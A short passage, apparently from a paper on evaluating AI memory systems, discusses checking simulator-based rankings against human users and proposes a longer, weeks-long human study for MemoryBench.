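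Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the systems still rank in the same order. MemoryBench would need a longer version of this test, in which the same people used each memory system for weeks on their own work, so that their early complaints could improve later answers.
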